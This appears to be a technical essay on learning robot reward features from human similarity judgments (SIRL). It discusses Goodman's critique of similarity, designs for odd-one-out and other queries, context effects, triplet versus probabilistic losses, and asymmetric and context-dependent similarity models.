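The person picks a and b as the most similar pair, so SIRL's loss pulls the safe path and the dangerous one together and pushes away the other safe path. The person answered correctly, because a and b are alike in most ways.

If the embedding keeps a coordinate for the hazard, a and b stay apart, and the reward model can give that coordinate a weight of −10. But an embedding with too few dimensions has to omit some features, and a rare hazard is likely to be one of them. If 2% of trajectories pass over the keyboard, only about 6% of random queries include even one of them, so ignoring the hazard adds very little to the similarity loss.

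*Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), the French translation of Goodman's 1972 essay on similarity, gives a similar example with three glasses. The first two look more alike because both contain a colorless liquid, while the liquid in the third is bright red. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with vegetable dye, so someone who is thirsty should group the first and third together.

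### Is there one representation to recover?

Goodman's wider argument challenges the idea that people have a set of features for SIRL to recover. He treats every class of things as a property that its members share. In a world of three things, each pair shares two properties, because both members belong to the class of just those two and to the class of all three. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so no pair is more similar than any other until someone decides which properties are important.

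The same result follows from the contrast model. If each of Goodman's properties has a salience of 1, the squared distance D is 2ⁿ⁻¹ for every pair, so people could only answer an odd-one-out query at random. Everything we learn from a similarity judgment therefore comes from the weights people give to properties.

Goodman argues that these weights change with the person and the purpose. At an airport, a bystander may compare bags by shape, size and color, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going. Once someone states the relevant property, the notion of similarity is redundant, because "these bags are similar in destination" means that they have the same destination.

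Goodman also argues that laboratory experiments on the similarity of colors or sounds create a measure of similarity instead of reflecting an existing one, because nobody can say which conditions count as ordinary. SIRL's user study is open to this criticism because its participants heard which two features were of interest, along with examples of preferences about them, before they answered any similarity queries. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered' their internal representation". The study can show that people can convey features they have been told about, but it provides little evidence that they had those features in mind beforehand.

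Goodman also describes three discs. One is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a color, but no color is common to all three. Knowing that every pair is similar is therefore not enough to determine which properties the discs have.

This problem remains even with exact distances. If each color has a salience of 1, the squared distance between any two discs is 2. The distances would be the same if all three discs shared a single property and each had one property of its own. Either description allows any reward on these three discs, because a linear function can assign any three values to the corners of a triangle. But the descriptions differ for a new disc. A completely red disc shares a color with two of the original discs, while the alternative description gives no way to place it. Good generalization therefore requires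 more than the right distances between the training items.

Psychologists have mainly replied to Goodman that similarity is flexible without being arbitrary. Medin and colleagues argue that the process of comparing two things systematically determines which properties count. They also point out that a similarity judgment usually combines many properties, and that how people combine them needs explaining even when the properties are known. Such a judgment can be useful because it covers many properties. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that resembles a rattlesnake has reason to be careful, even without knowing which shared properties go with venom.

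Defenders of similarity can also point out that results are stable across experiments and that people agree fairly well with each other. Medin and colleagues consider the skeptical reply that experimenters and participants may share assumptions about what is relevant. Such assumptions could help robot designers, but only if the eventual users share them too.

The replies only partly defend SIRL's aim of reconstructing "the user's representation". Even a systematic process of judging similarity can change an item's features from one comparison to the next, as in the severe reading of context effects. Goldstone and colleagues therefore look for stability in the process rather than in its results, but SIRL's frozen embedding depends on stable results.

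In a related criticism, *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging what is similar, so features cannot be defined in advance or independently of context. Medin and colleagues cite an example by Shanon in which several aunts look at a newborn nephew, and each sees the features of a different ancestor in the same face. This is a problem for Tversky's theory, which starts from a list of features. Tversky himself wrote that people must first extract the relevant features from everything they know about an object. SIRL does not need the list in advance, but without one, researchers cannot directly check whether an embedding matches the features a person uses.

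Learning a reward does not require such a match. The three groups at the airport disagree about which bags are alike, but an embedding that records shape, size, color, weight, owner and destination is enough for all three. Even if people notice different features of a trajectory from one comparison to the next, its distance from the laptop stays the same. An embedding can include every feature that people use in some context, although no single similarity judgment uses them all.

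Pooling judgments from different people or contexts weakens the features that only some of them use. If a third of people give destination a weight of 1 and the rest ignore it, an embedding that reproduces the average squared distance gives it a weight of 1/3, which makes the L2 penalty on it three times as strong. That loss is manageable, but Goodman's objection is stronger for purposes that nobody had in mind when answering. A customs officer cares about what is inside the bags, and if nobody who compared them thought about the contents, the embedding may give the same coordinates to a bag of clothes and a bag of explosives.

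## How should similarity queries be designed?

Odd-one-out queries are a good default for learning reward features, because they don't have to ask how similar one trajectory is to another in a particular order, and each answer yields two comparisons. Their weakness is that the third trajectory can change which features people notice. Researchers can limit this problem by varying the third trajectory and reserving some queries to measure consistency. They also have to decide whether to tell people what the comparison is for and whose answers to collect, including whether AI models can answer in place of people.

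### Six ways to ask

The table compares six formats for collecting similarity judgments. For each format, it shows how many trajectories a person must watch before answering and how many comparisons of the form "this pair is more similar than that one" each answer yields.

| Format | Trajectories to watch | Comparisons per answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out | 3 | 2 | The third trajectory affects which features people notice |
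| Anchored, two options | 3 | 1 | The wording favors one option |
| Pair against pair | 4 | 1 | People judge the two pairs on different grounds |
| Ranking four options against a reference | 5 | 6 | The wording favors some options, and people forget details |
| Rating one pair | 2 | None until a second rating | People use the scale differently |
| Arranging six pairs along a line | 12 | 15 | People lose track of the trajectories |

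People can compare pictures at a glance, but robot movements take time to watch. If each clip lasts 10 seconds, a comparison requires 15 seconds of viewing in the odd-one-out format, 30 in the anchored format and 40 for pair against pair. Ranking and arranging require only about 8 seconds per comparison. However, all the comparisons from one ranking come from the same display, so any context effect influences all of them, and few people could keep twelve robot movements in mind.

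Odd-one-out queries work well with large crowds. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses THINGS, a public collection in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgments of 1,854 object images. Even that many judgments cover less than 0.5% of the 1.06 billion possible image triplets.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) calls odd-one-out and anchored queries "equivalent", but only an anchored query can show which of two similar trajectories is closer to a third.

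Converting one format into another can therefore introduce errors. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) used data from people who saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into six odd-one-out triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one rejected image. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the chosen images are more similar to each other than to the rejected one. The assumption fails if, for example, the images lie on a line with the query at 0, the chosen images at −1 and 1, and a rejected image at 1.5. It is safer to keep the 12 comparisons that people actually made, each between a chosen and a rejected image's similarity to the query.

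Pair-against-pair queries can compare pairs that have no item in common. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, used this format with words and images, asking 115 people 25 questions each. However, people may judge one pair by appearance and the other by use.

Ratings are simple to collect, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) uses 360 rock images, which form 64,620 pairs. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

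Ranking avoids the vote-splitting that affects single choices, which is why Evers and Lakens used it.

Arrangement also gives a lot of information per answer. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 people drag pairs of faces onto a vertical line according to how different they looked. Arranging single items on a flat screen would be a worse way to study whether similarity is a distance, because the answers would be distances in a plane, which would satisfy symmetry and the triangle inequality however people judged similarity.

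### How wording can reverse an anchored answer

In an anchored query, the researcher can ask "Which is t more like, x or y?" or "Which is more like t, x or y?" Tversky's contrast model allows these questions to have opposite answers. Suppose the target t has four equally salient features. Option x shares three of them and has five more of its own, while option y shares two and has no others. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarities are:

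| Statement | Similarity for x | Similarity for y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "t is like …" | 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.2 | 2 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 | x |
| "… is like t" | 3 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.2 | 2 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 | y |

The five extra features count heavily against x only when x is the subject. In general, changing the wording shifts the advantage of x over y by (α − β)(f(X) − f(Y)), where f(X) and f(Y) are the total saliences of the two options. Here the shift is 0.6 × (8 − 2) = 3.6, from 0.8 in favor of x to 2.8 in favor of y. The salience of the target cancels out, so the reversal would not occur if the two options were equally salient.

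Reversals like this are probably rare, since large replications found almost no effect of direction on ratings, but they are easy to guard against. For training a symmetric embedding, it is better to ask half of the queries in each direction. Fixed wording is appropriate when the direction matters to the question, such as whether a new movement resembles an approved demonstration.

Counterbalancing can make consistent respondents look indecisive. In the example, half of the answers would favor x and half y. Researchers should therefore record the wording with each answer.

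### Varying the third trajectory

The third trajectory in an odd-one-out query influences how people compare the other two. If it often tilts the cup, people will think more about tilt, and the embedding may give tilt too much weight. Choosing the third trajectory at random and showing the same pair with several different ones partly averages out these effects.

People's answers can change with the third trajectory even when the distances between trajectories are fixed, so a changed answer alone isn't evidence of a context effect. Suppose trajectory a is at 0 on a line and b is at 2. People should pair a with b if the third trajectory is at 9, but pair b with the third if it is at 3. Evidence of a context effect has to come from contradictory answers, such as the four-item cycle. Random queries rarely overlap enough to reveal any.

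Researchers therefore need to reserve some queries for consistency checks. Participants in SIRL's user study answered 100 similarity queries each. In a study with the same number of queries, 12 could cover every triplet from three sets of four trajectories, another 12 could repeat those queries with the positions shuffled, and the remaining 76 could be new. If a set produces more contradictions than would be expected from how often participants change their answers on the repeats, context is the likely cause. Ten participants would provide 30 sets, and about 11 would be contradictory if everyone answered at random. Thirty sets are enough to detect a large problem but not a subtle one.

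*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a test-retest consistency of 0.863 for people's most common answer to odd-one-out queries about objects. An individual's answers are presumably less consistent. Li and colleagues did not give all participants a shared set of repeated questions, so they cannot separate one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. They plan to add such questions.

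For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), Wang, Nitzan and colleagues collected about a million judgments of 24,342 image triplets. They used two safeguards that would also suit robot queries. Some triplets showed the same image twice, so only one answer was correct, and the researchers excluded sessions that failed these checks. People could also answer "can't tell", and the researchers dropped from the test set any question that at least three of five people answered this way. Without this option, a person who finds all three pairs equally similar has to guess, and SIRL's loss then pulls the guessed pair together.

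Random triplets can also be too easy. Wang and colleagues found that one image often differed from the other two in every respect. They instead had a language model write prompts for an image generator, so that each image would be the odd one out in some respects but not others. A robot's planner could similarly vary height, speed and distance from the laptop independently. This method covers only the properties someone thought to vary, so some queries should remain random.

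### Should the question state a purpose?

A researcher could show people three trajectories and ask which two are most similar "for deciding whether the robot was careful". Stating the purpose should reduce context effects, because people don't have to infer what matters by looking at the third trajectory.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much the purpose of a similarity query can change people's answers. They asked participants which image was most different overall, and which was most different in named aspects such as lighting or pose. DreamSim, an existing similarity measure that gives the same answer whatever the question, agreed with people 65.1% of the time on overall similarity, but only 50.5% of the time across all the questions, most of which named an aspect.

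But stating a purpose gives up the task-neutrality that motivated SIRL, and the embedding may lose features that don't matter for carefulness, such as noise.

A very narrow purpose also makes the similarity query pointless. Suppose people judge which behaviors are most similar in how much they like them, and the rewards of three behaviors are 0, 1 and 10. They will pair the first two, but their answer doesn't show whether they like the third behavior more or less than the others, which a preference query would show.

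A reasonable compromise is for some queries to name one of several broad purposes, such as carefulness, efficiency or politeness, and for the rest to leave the purpose open. The embedding can then keep features that matter for any of them. This requires more answers, and someone has to think of the purposes in advance, which brings back part of the problem with hand-written features.

### What participants found difficult

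In the user study by Bobu and colleagues, participants watched a simulated robot arm on a screen. They could rotate the view, replay the movements and see each path as a line, but some reported that their similarity judgments changed with the viewpoint. Two paths at different heights can look identical from directly above, and height above the table was one of the two features in the study. Showing every trajectory from the same two angles would be an easy improvement.

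Some participants also struggled to trade off height against distance from the laptop. Suppose trajectories a and b are equally far from the laptop, and b and c are equally high. Whether b is more similar to a or to c depends on how much each feature matters, which a reward model can learn later from preferences. A query with two trajectories that match in both features and a third that differs in one is easier to answer and more useful for finding features.

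The researcher doesn't know all the relevant features beforehand. Bobu and colleagues suggest building the embedding in rounds and using the current estimate to design the next queries. In simulation, a researcher could also change one part of a movement at a time.

Bobu and colleagues propose using response time, which varied between queries, as a measure of confidence. This seems promising, but a slow answer may only mean that someone replayed a clip, so the interface should record replays too.

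### Choosing queries actively

SIRL's queries were random, and Bobu and colleagues leave active selection to future work. One approach is to train several embeddings on the same answers, then ask people about the triplets where the embeddings disagree.

The closest evidence comes from a study of faces, in which Guo and colleagues compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training. With random pairs of synthetic faces seen from the front, no network predicted human judgments significantly better than another. Clear differences appeared when the researchers chose pairs for which the networks made conflicting predictions. Selection mattered less with photorealistic faces, where random pairs separated the best network from the other five.

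Active selection has two drawbacks for learning reward features. Embeddings' predictions tend to differ on triplets in which two pairs are almost equally similar, and these are the triplets in which context can most easily change the answer. If the same few trajectories keep appearing, their context effects no longer average out. The embeddings can also all miss the same feature. If none of them represents a rare hazard, for example, their predictions will not differ over it, and the selection rule will never select queries to test for it.

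Researchers can limit how often any trajectory appears and keep a random set of queries for testing. They can also show known hazards more often than random sampling would. For example, if the share of trajectories that pass over the keyboard is raised from 2% to 20%, the share of queries with at least one such trajectory rises from 6% to 49%.

### Pooling people or modeling individuals

People often disagree about similarity. Li and colleagues had 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, and the two agreed on only 52.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. Li and colleagues see much of this disagreement as real diversity, but they paired the words at random, so many of the questions may not have had a clear answer.

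Modeling each person separately would require too much data. Each participant gave 100 answers, but in SIRL's larger simulated environment, an embedding trained from scratch on that many answers performed no better than random. Bobu and colleagues therefore pooled the answers of all ten participants.

An intermediate option is to learn shared features from everyone and fit separate weights for each person, as Barreto and colleagues did with preferences. This requires recording who gave each answer. The choice of participants also matters. SIRL's participants were 20 to 28 years old and mostly had a technical background, so they may not have noticed things that would bother a frail person living with a robot.

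### Can AI models answer instead?

AI models can answer many more queries than people can. Sanders and colleagues had several vision-language models, which process both images and text, rate all 64,620 pairs of rocks. The researchers then turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space and aligned it with the human one. The models' dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.75 on average for GPT-4o and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for hue.

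The spaces derived from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout better predicted how people sorted rocks into categories than a space derived from human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a "denoised" version of human perception. That is plausible, but the models had an advantage because they rated every pair, while the human ratings were sparse.

Results on comparative judgments are more mixed. None of these benchmarks includes robot trajectories.

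| Benchmark | Chance | Agreement of AI models with people | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, odd-one-out, mostly with a named aspect | 33% | GPT-5.4 55.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.4%, fine-tuned model 64.7% | About 59% |
| Li and colleagues, pair against pair | 50% | Multimodal embeddings 52–57%, text embeddings 57–69% | 53% |
| Born and colleagues, triplets derived from choices around a query image | 33% | Original embeddings 39–58%, context-sensitive models 54–69% | Not measured directly |

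Wang and colleagues put human agreement at 67.5%, but their formula can count the same person's vote twice. Correcting for this, with an average of 4.7 votes per question, two different people would agree about 59% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore matched a randomly chosen person about as often as another person would when it scored each pair separately, and its agreement rose to 62.0% when it saw all three images together. There is still room for improvement, since the fine-tuned model did better and a model that always gave the most common human answer would do better than any single person.

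A model that matches people's similarity judgments on average may not reproduce their context effects. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Tversky and Gati's country pairs to eight language models. They tested 96 combinations of model, wording and randomness setting, and counted a combination as human-like if its ratings were asymmetric when separate prompts asked about each direction but not when one prompt asked about both. Only nine qualified, and about five of the 96 would show a significant asymmetry by chance. The criterion was also doubtful, because Aguilar and Medin had found nearly the opposite pattern in people.

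Born and colleagues' context-sensitive models predicted answers 7 to 10 percentage points better than models they had retrained without context. Part of this gain may simply come from having the query image as input, because the models without context never received the image around which people had made their choices.

AI models also show context effects. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), a model picking the odd one out relied more on shape when shown three objects than when shown four or more, for no obvious reason. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) reports that incidental images distorted models' ratings of words more than they distorted people's. Several small models in *More Accurate, Less Human* almost always chose the item in the same position, whatever it was.

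People and language models may also judge similarity on different grounds. A few examples in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggest that people sometimes match words by association ("cat" with "meow"), while language models more often match them by type ("cat" with "rat"). *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier work in which the structure of language models' concepts varied with the task, while the structure of people's concepts was consistent across cultures.

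Taking the majority answer from several models may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' and people's preferences on community-health questions and found that the models agreed with one another much more than with people (kappa 0.445 versus 0.128). These preferences concerned quality, not similarity.

AI models can already help remove queries that are too easy and suggest aspects to vary. They could also supply a first embedding that researchers then correct using human answers, provided that researchers check it against people's judgments of the same robot tasks and present the items in each query in every order. But a model that predicts what people in general find similar cannot show what a particular household cares about, so the people who will live with the robot should answer at least some of the queries themselves, especially those about rare hazards.

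## Which similarity models and loss functions fit non-metric judgments?

For odd-one-out answers, a symmetric distance trained with a probabilistic loss is a better default than SIRL's triplet loss because it can represent how much people disagree. An asymmetric model has no advantage here, since these answers don't show whether A is more similar to B than B is to A. Two extensions worth testing are a bias term for each trajectory, to account for its salience, and feature weights that depend on context.

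### The triplet loss under contradiction

Suppose people see trajectories a, b and c many times. A share p of the answers is ab, and the rest are bc. Let g = d(b, c) − d(a, b) be the gap between the two squared distances, and suppose a and c are so far apart that comparisons with ac add no loss. Each answer for ab then adds max(α − g, 0) to the loss, and each answer for bc adds max(α + g, 0), where α is the margin. For gaps between −α and α, the average loss is

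p(α − g) + (1 − p)(α + g) = α − (2p − 1)g

This loss is a straight line in g between −α and α, so its lowest point is at one end. If more than half of the answers are ab, the best gap is α, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. If exactly half are ab, every gap in that range has the same loss, and the result depends on where training started.

Cycles make the loss even more sensitive to the mix of answers. Take the four-item cycle again, in which ab beats bc, bc beats cd, cd beats da, and da beats ab. If each answer occurs ten times, placing the trajectories at the corners of a large square gives the lowest possible loss. An arrangement that satisfies three of the answers by the full margin and gets the fourth badly wrong has the same loss. With a margin of 1, its gaps are 1, 1, 1 and −3. If the fourth answer occurs only nine times, this arrangement has a strictly lower loss than the square.

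The margin mostly sets the unit of distance. If the embedding can grow freely, doubling the margin doubles all the squared distances and changes nothing else. But if the network limits the length of its vectors, or a penalty keeps them short, a large margin may be impossible to satisfy for every answer at once, even when the answers are consistent.

The triplet loss can still be useful with real human answers. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) combined it with an ordinary classification loss. They trained one network on 4,000 similarity answers about butterflies and moths, and another on 2,000 about chest X-rays. Laypeople then classified X-rays with the help of the labeled examples that were most similar according to the network. Their accuracy was 79.1% when the network had learned from both similarity answers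 and labels, and 63.8% when it had learned only from labels.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues also removed similarity answers that conflicted with the class labels. This improved decisions, but the chosen examples looked slightly less similar. Removing similarity answers that conflict with preferences might likewise help with one reward but lose features that other rewards need.

### Losses that treat contradictions as noise

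Probabilistic losses assume that people sometimes give different answers to the same question. Stochastic triplet embedding and the crowd kernel are two standard examples. If r is the reference item, x the option a person chose and y the one they rejected, the probabilities of the answer are

Stochastic triplet embedding: P = e^−d(r, x) / (e^−d(r, x) + e^−d(r, y))

Crowd kernel: P = (μ + d(r, y)) / (2μ + d(r, x) + d(r, y))

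The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with negative squared distance in place of reward. In the second, the small constant μ keeps the formula stable when the distances are near zero. Training minimizes −log P, summed over the answers.

With stochastic triplet embedding, the best gap for a question with divided answers is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the majority's share of the answers. The gap is 0.04 for a 51% majority, 0.41 for 60% and 2.20 for 90%, whereas the triplet loss gives the same gap in all three cases. In the cycle with 10, 10, 10 and 9 answers, the gaps are about 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.16, so one missing answer has little effect.

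The same idea extends to odd-one-out queries:

P(ab from a, b, c) = e^−d(a, b) / (e^−d(a, b) + e^−d(b, c) + e^−d(a, c))

A probabilistic loss can still be vulnerable to gross errors. In stochastic triplet embedding, the probability of an answer levels off near zero as the violation grows, but its negative logarithm keeps growing. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) describes the method as giving large violations nearly constant penalties, which is true only of the probability. Amid, Vlassis and Warmuth (2016), in *Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking*, point out that a single inconsistent answer can dominate a loss that keeps growing, and propose one with a cap. With both of its parameters set to 2, their loss equals 1 − P, where P is the crowd-kernel probability for μ = 1. The table shows the loss for one answer.

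| Squared distances to the chosen and rejected options | Triplet loss, margin 1 | Stochastic triplet embedding | Crowd kernel, μ = 1 | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 3.05 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 and 1 | 100 | 99 | 3.94 | 0.98 |

Amid and colleagues tested the cap on images of handwritten digits by reversing 20% of the triplets. A heavy-tailed variant of stochastic triplet embedding no longer produced a meaningful embedding, while the capped method was almost unaffected.

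Capping the loss works for slips, such as pressing the wrong key, but not for real disagreement. If 60% of people choose x and 40% choose y, and the model gives x probability P, the average capped loss is 0.6(1 − P) + 0.4P. This is lowest when P is 1, so the embedding doesn't reflect the minority's judgments.

The choice of loss may matter less for predicting answers than these examples suggest. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, compared ten methods in about 500 experiments on 15 datasets. Simple methods that adjust the points' coordinates directly did better than elaborate ones. With little noise, a method that uses a hinge loss on unsquared distances matched or beat all the others. With more noise, the simple methods performed about equally well. However, Vankadara and colleagues generated their triplets from true Euclidean distances,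 so their results provide little evidence about context effects.

A similarity model that gives each pair a single distance cannot fit a stable cycle of judgments, whatever the loss function. If one person gives the same four cyclic answers every time, stochastic triplet embedding gives the neighboring pairs equal distances and assigns each answer a probability of one half. When people reliably repeat answers that the model predicts with such uncertainty, it is a sign that the similarity model itself is wrong.

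### Models with extra parameters

The table lists the main ways to extend a symmetric model. A quasimetric is a distance that may be asymmetric but obeys the triangle inequality.

| Model | Extra parameters | Data that can identify them | What the reward model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience bias | One per trajectory, or one more network output | Odd-one-out answers, if the embedding has few dimensions | The vector, with the bias set aside |
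| Directional bias | One per trajectory | Comparisons in both directions | The vector, with the bias discarded |
| Density model | Two weights and a radius | The same pairs in sets of different density | The vector, with the density terms discarded |
| Contrast-model layer | A bank of feature vectors and three weights | Comparisons in both directions, to separate two of the weights | A vector of feature amounts |
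| Quasimetric | Up to one more weight per coordinate | Comparisons in both directions | The vector, with the directional weights discarded |
| Context weights | One set per purpose, or a rule that computes them | The same pairs in several contexts | The vector, with context weights kept separately |

### Biases for individual items

The simplest explanation for asymmetry is that some items attract comparisons more than others. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes a general model of this kind, which Holman proposed in 1979 and Nosofsky reviewed in 1991:

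S(a, b) = F(s(a, b) + r(a) + c(b))

Here, s is a symmetric similarity, r(a) is the bias of the first item, c(b) is the bias of the second, and F is any increasing function. Tversky's contrast model fits this form when salience is additive, because it then equals a symmetric similarity plus a term for each item.

The biases have a part that depends on direction and a part that does not. Let m = ½(r + c) and q = ½(r − c). Then

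r(a) + c(b) = (m(a) + m(b)) + (q(a) − q(b))

Reversing the comparison leaves the first bracket unchanged and flips the sign of the second. Odd-one-out answers can reveal m, which we call the salience bias, but not the directional bias q.

Estimating the directional bias takes a lot of data. Johannesson had six people rate all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries, and fitted a model with one prominence value per country. Its average error was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for a symmetric model that averaged the two directions. This comparison overstates the prominence model's advantage, because the measure divides each error by the observed rating, which can favor a symmetric prediction below the average. If someone gives ratings of 2 and 10 in the two directions, the average of 6 is wrong by 200% and 40%, while a symmetric prediction of 2.3 is wrong by 15% and 77%. Even with the comparison tilted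 in their favor, the models with biases matched the symmetric model's best result only when no more than about 15 of the 72 ratings were missing.

Such biases may also reflect how often people have seen an item rather than what the item is like. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, people rated pairs of color patches before and after an unrelated task that showed some colors ten times as often as others, and their ratings became more asymmetric. A robot trajectory that appears in many queries might acquire a bias in the same way, which is a reason not to use the directional bias as a reward feature.

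The salience bias is more useful for SIRL. It can be added to the probabilistic model for odd-one-out answers:

P(ab from a, b, c) ∝ e^(−d(a, b) + m(a) + m(b))

In an earlier example, a person whose judgments followed the contrast model picked b and c as the most similar pair, although a and b differed in fewer features. Suppose the squared distances are 4 for ab, 6 for bc and 10 for ac, and the biases are 1 for a, 3 for b and 6 for c. The pairs then score 0, 3 and −3, and the model predicts bc with a probability of 95%. The embedding can therefore fit this choice without moving a away from b.

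The bias represents salience separately, so the network is less likely to encode it as distance from the center. This works only if the embedding has few dimensions, because with enough dimensions the positions can reproduce the effect of any set of biases. Discarding the bias is also risky, because a trajectory may stand out for a reason that matters, such as nearly hitting someone. It is safer to keep the bias and check whether it improves predictions of preferences.

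Krumhansl's density model explains asymmetry by an item's neighbors instead of its salience:

d′(a, b) = d(a, b) + uD(a) + vD(b)

D(a) measures how crowded the region around a is, for example by counting the items within a certain radius. The weights u and v are positive. Items in crowded regions should seem less similar, perhaps because people make finer distinctions there. If so, showing people many hazardous trajectories would make them see larger differences between those trajectories.

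Krumhansl supported the model by reanalysing existing data, in which density varied along with other properties. In one set of data on digits, density correlated at 0.77 with the number of shared features. Corter therefore varied density directly. In his first experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of nine ellipses, plus three more that crowded one of two targets. The model predicted that the crowded target would seem less similar to the other ellipses, but the difference was small, in the opposite direction and not significant. Two more rating experiments and two on telling items apart also found no effect. Density mattered only when people identified items by name, which Corter attributes to how they choose between names. Researchers can therefore show extra hazards without correcting for density.

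### Contrast-model layers

*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) turns the contrast model into a neural network layer trainable by gradient descent. Each object is a vector x, and each feature is a learned vector fₖ of the same dimension. An object has a feature if the dot product x · fₖ is positive, and its value is the amount of the feature. For each feature that two objects share, the layer combines their amounts, for example by multiplying them. For distinctive features, which only one of the objects has, one version adds up the amounts.

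Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), object a is (2, −1), and object b is (1, 3). Object a has 2 units of the first feature and none of the second, while b has 1 and 3 units. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

S(a, b) = 2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

S(b, a) = 2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = −0.4

For SIRL's six-dimensional embedding, a bank of 20 features would add 123 parameters: six for each feature, plus θ, α and β.

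Doumbouya and colleagues tested the Tversky layer on image recognition and text prediction. On a benchmark of bird species, replacing the last layer of a frozen image network with a Tversky layer raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.9%. When they trained the whole pretrained network, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 83.6% and 83.7%. In a small language model trained from scratch, Tversky layers lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 136.0 to 125.9 and used 34.8% fewer parameters than ordinary layers. But in a pretrained model that reused its word vectors as prototypes, the Tversky layer raised perplexity from 19.99 to 20.46.

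These results show that the layer can be useful, but not that it matches human similarity judgments, because none of the experiments used them. The gain with birds may come from the layer's ability to learn nonlinear boundaries or from its extra parameters. The trained networks learned a larger α than β, as Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts for people, but they were comparing inputs with learned prototypes, which is a different task from comparing two behaviors. Training can also be unreliable. On XOR, a simple logical function, even the best combination of rules for shared and distinctive features reached perfect accuracy in only 53% of runs.

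The layer's asymmetry doesn't help with odd-one-out answers. Averaging the two directions leaves only the sum α + β, so these answers can't separate α from β, however many are collected. Any difference between α and β after training comes from the starting values or a penalty. Anchored queries in both wordings could separate them, but detecting a 5-percentage-point shift in choices between wordings with 80% power takes about 1,600 answers per wording, and the country replications suggest that the shift is probably smaller.

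The layer might still help by separating shared from distinctive features, since θ can affect odd-one-out answers. If it does, the reward model should receive the feature amounts rather than the raw dot products, because the similarity answers don't constrain how far below zero a dot product is.

### Quasimetrics

Quasimetrics are better suited to travel. Suppose a robot uses 5 units of energy to climb one meter and 1 unit to descend one meter. If h is height, the cost of moving from a to b is

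d(a, b) = 5 max(h(b) − h(a), 0) + max(h(a) − h(b), 0)

Going up three meters takes 15 units and coming back takes 3. The triangle inequality must hold for the route that takes the fewest units, because going from a to b and then to c is one way for a robot to get from a to c.

Similarity judgments have no such route. A razor is like a knife and a knife is like a fork, but that gives no way to turn a razor into a fork. A quasimetric also drops the wrong axiom for these judgments, since it gives up symmetry, which ratings rarely violate by much, and keeps the triangle inequality, which has stronger evidence against it.

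The contrast model contains a quasimetric as a special case. If θ = 0 and the salience of a feature set is the sum of its features' saliences, the dissimilarity αf(A − B) + βf(B − A) obeys the triangle inequality, because any feature that a has and c lacks is either missing from b, or present in b and missing from c. For the toy train and the real train, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, this dissimilarity is 0.6 in one direction and 2.4 in the other. However, setting θ = 0 ignores shared features, and people do seem to give those weight.

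### Weights that depend on context

Context weights address context effects, the violation that can appear in odd-one-out data. According to Born and colleagues, Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric model can predict human judgments very well if its dimensions are rescaled for each context. On this mild reading, context changes the weight of each dimension, but a geometric model still works.

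Conditional similarity networks, which Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos introduced in 2017, apply this idea to learned embeddings. They learn one set of weights for each condition, such as the color or the shape of a shoe. For robot queries that name carefulness, efficiency or politeness, a six-dimensional embedding would need only 18 extra weights, but the dataset must record which condition each answer refers to.

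Born and colleagues instead compute the weights from a context image. Their model first turns each image into a vector of 768 numbers and adjusts it with a learned linear transformation. A second learned layer turns the context image c into a matrix A_c, and the similarity of images i and j is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted vectors, scaled to length 1. The matrix can stretch or shrink any direction in the embedding, and the model chooses the odd one out from the three similarities. In one example, people saw a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, with a deer as the context. They chose the canoe as the odd one out, and so did the context-sensitive model, while a model without context chose the dog.

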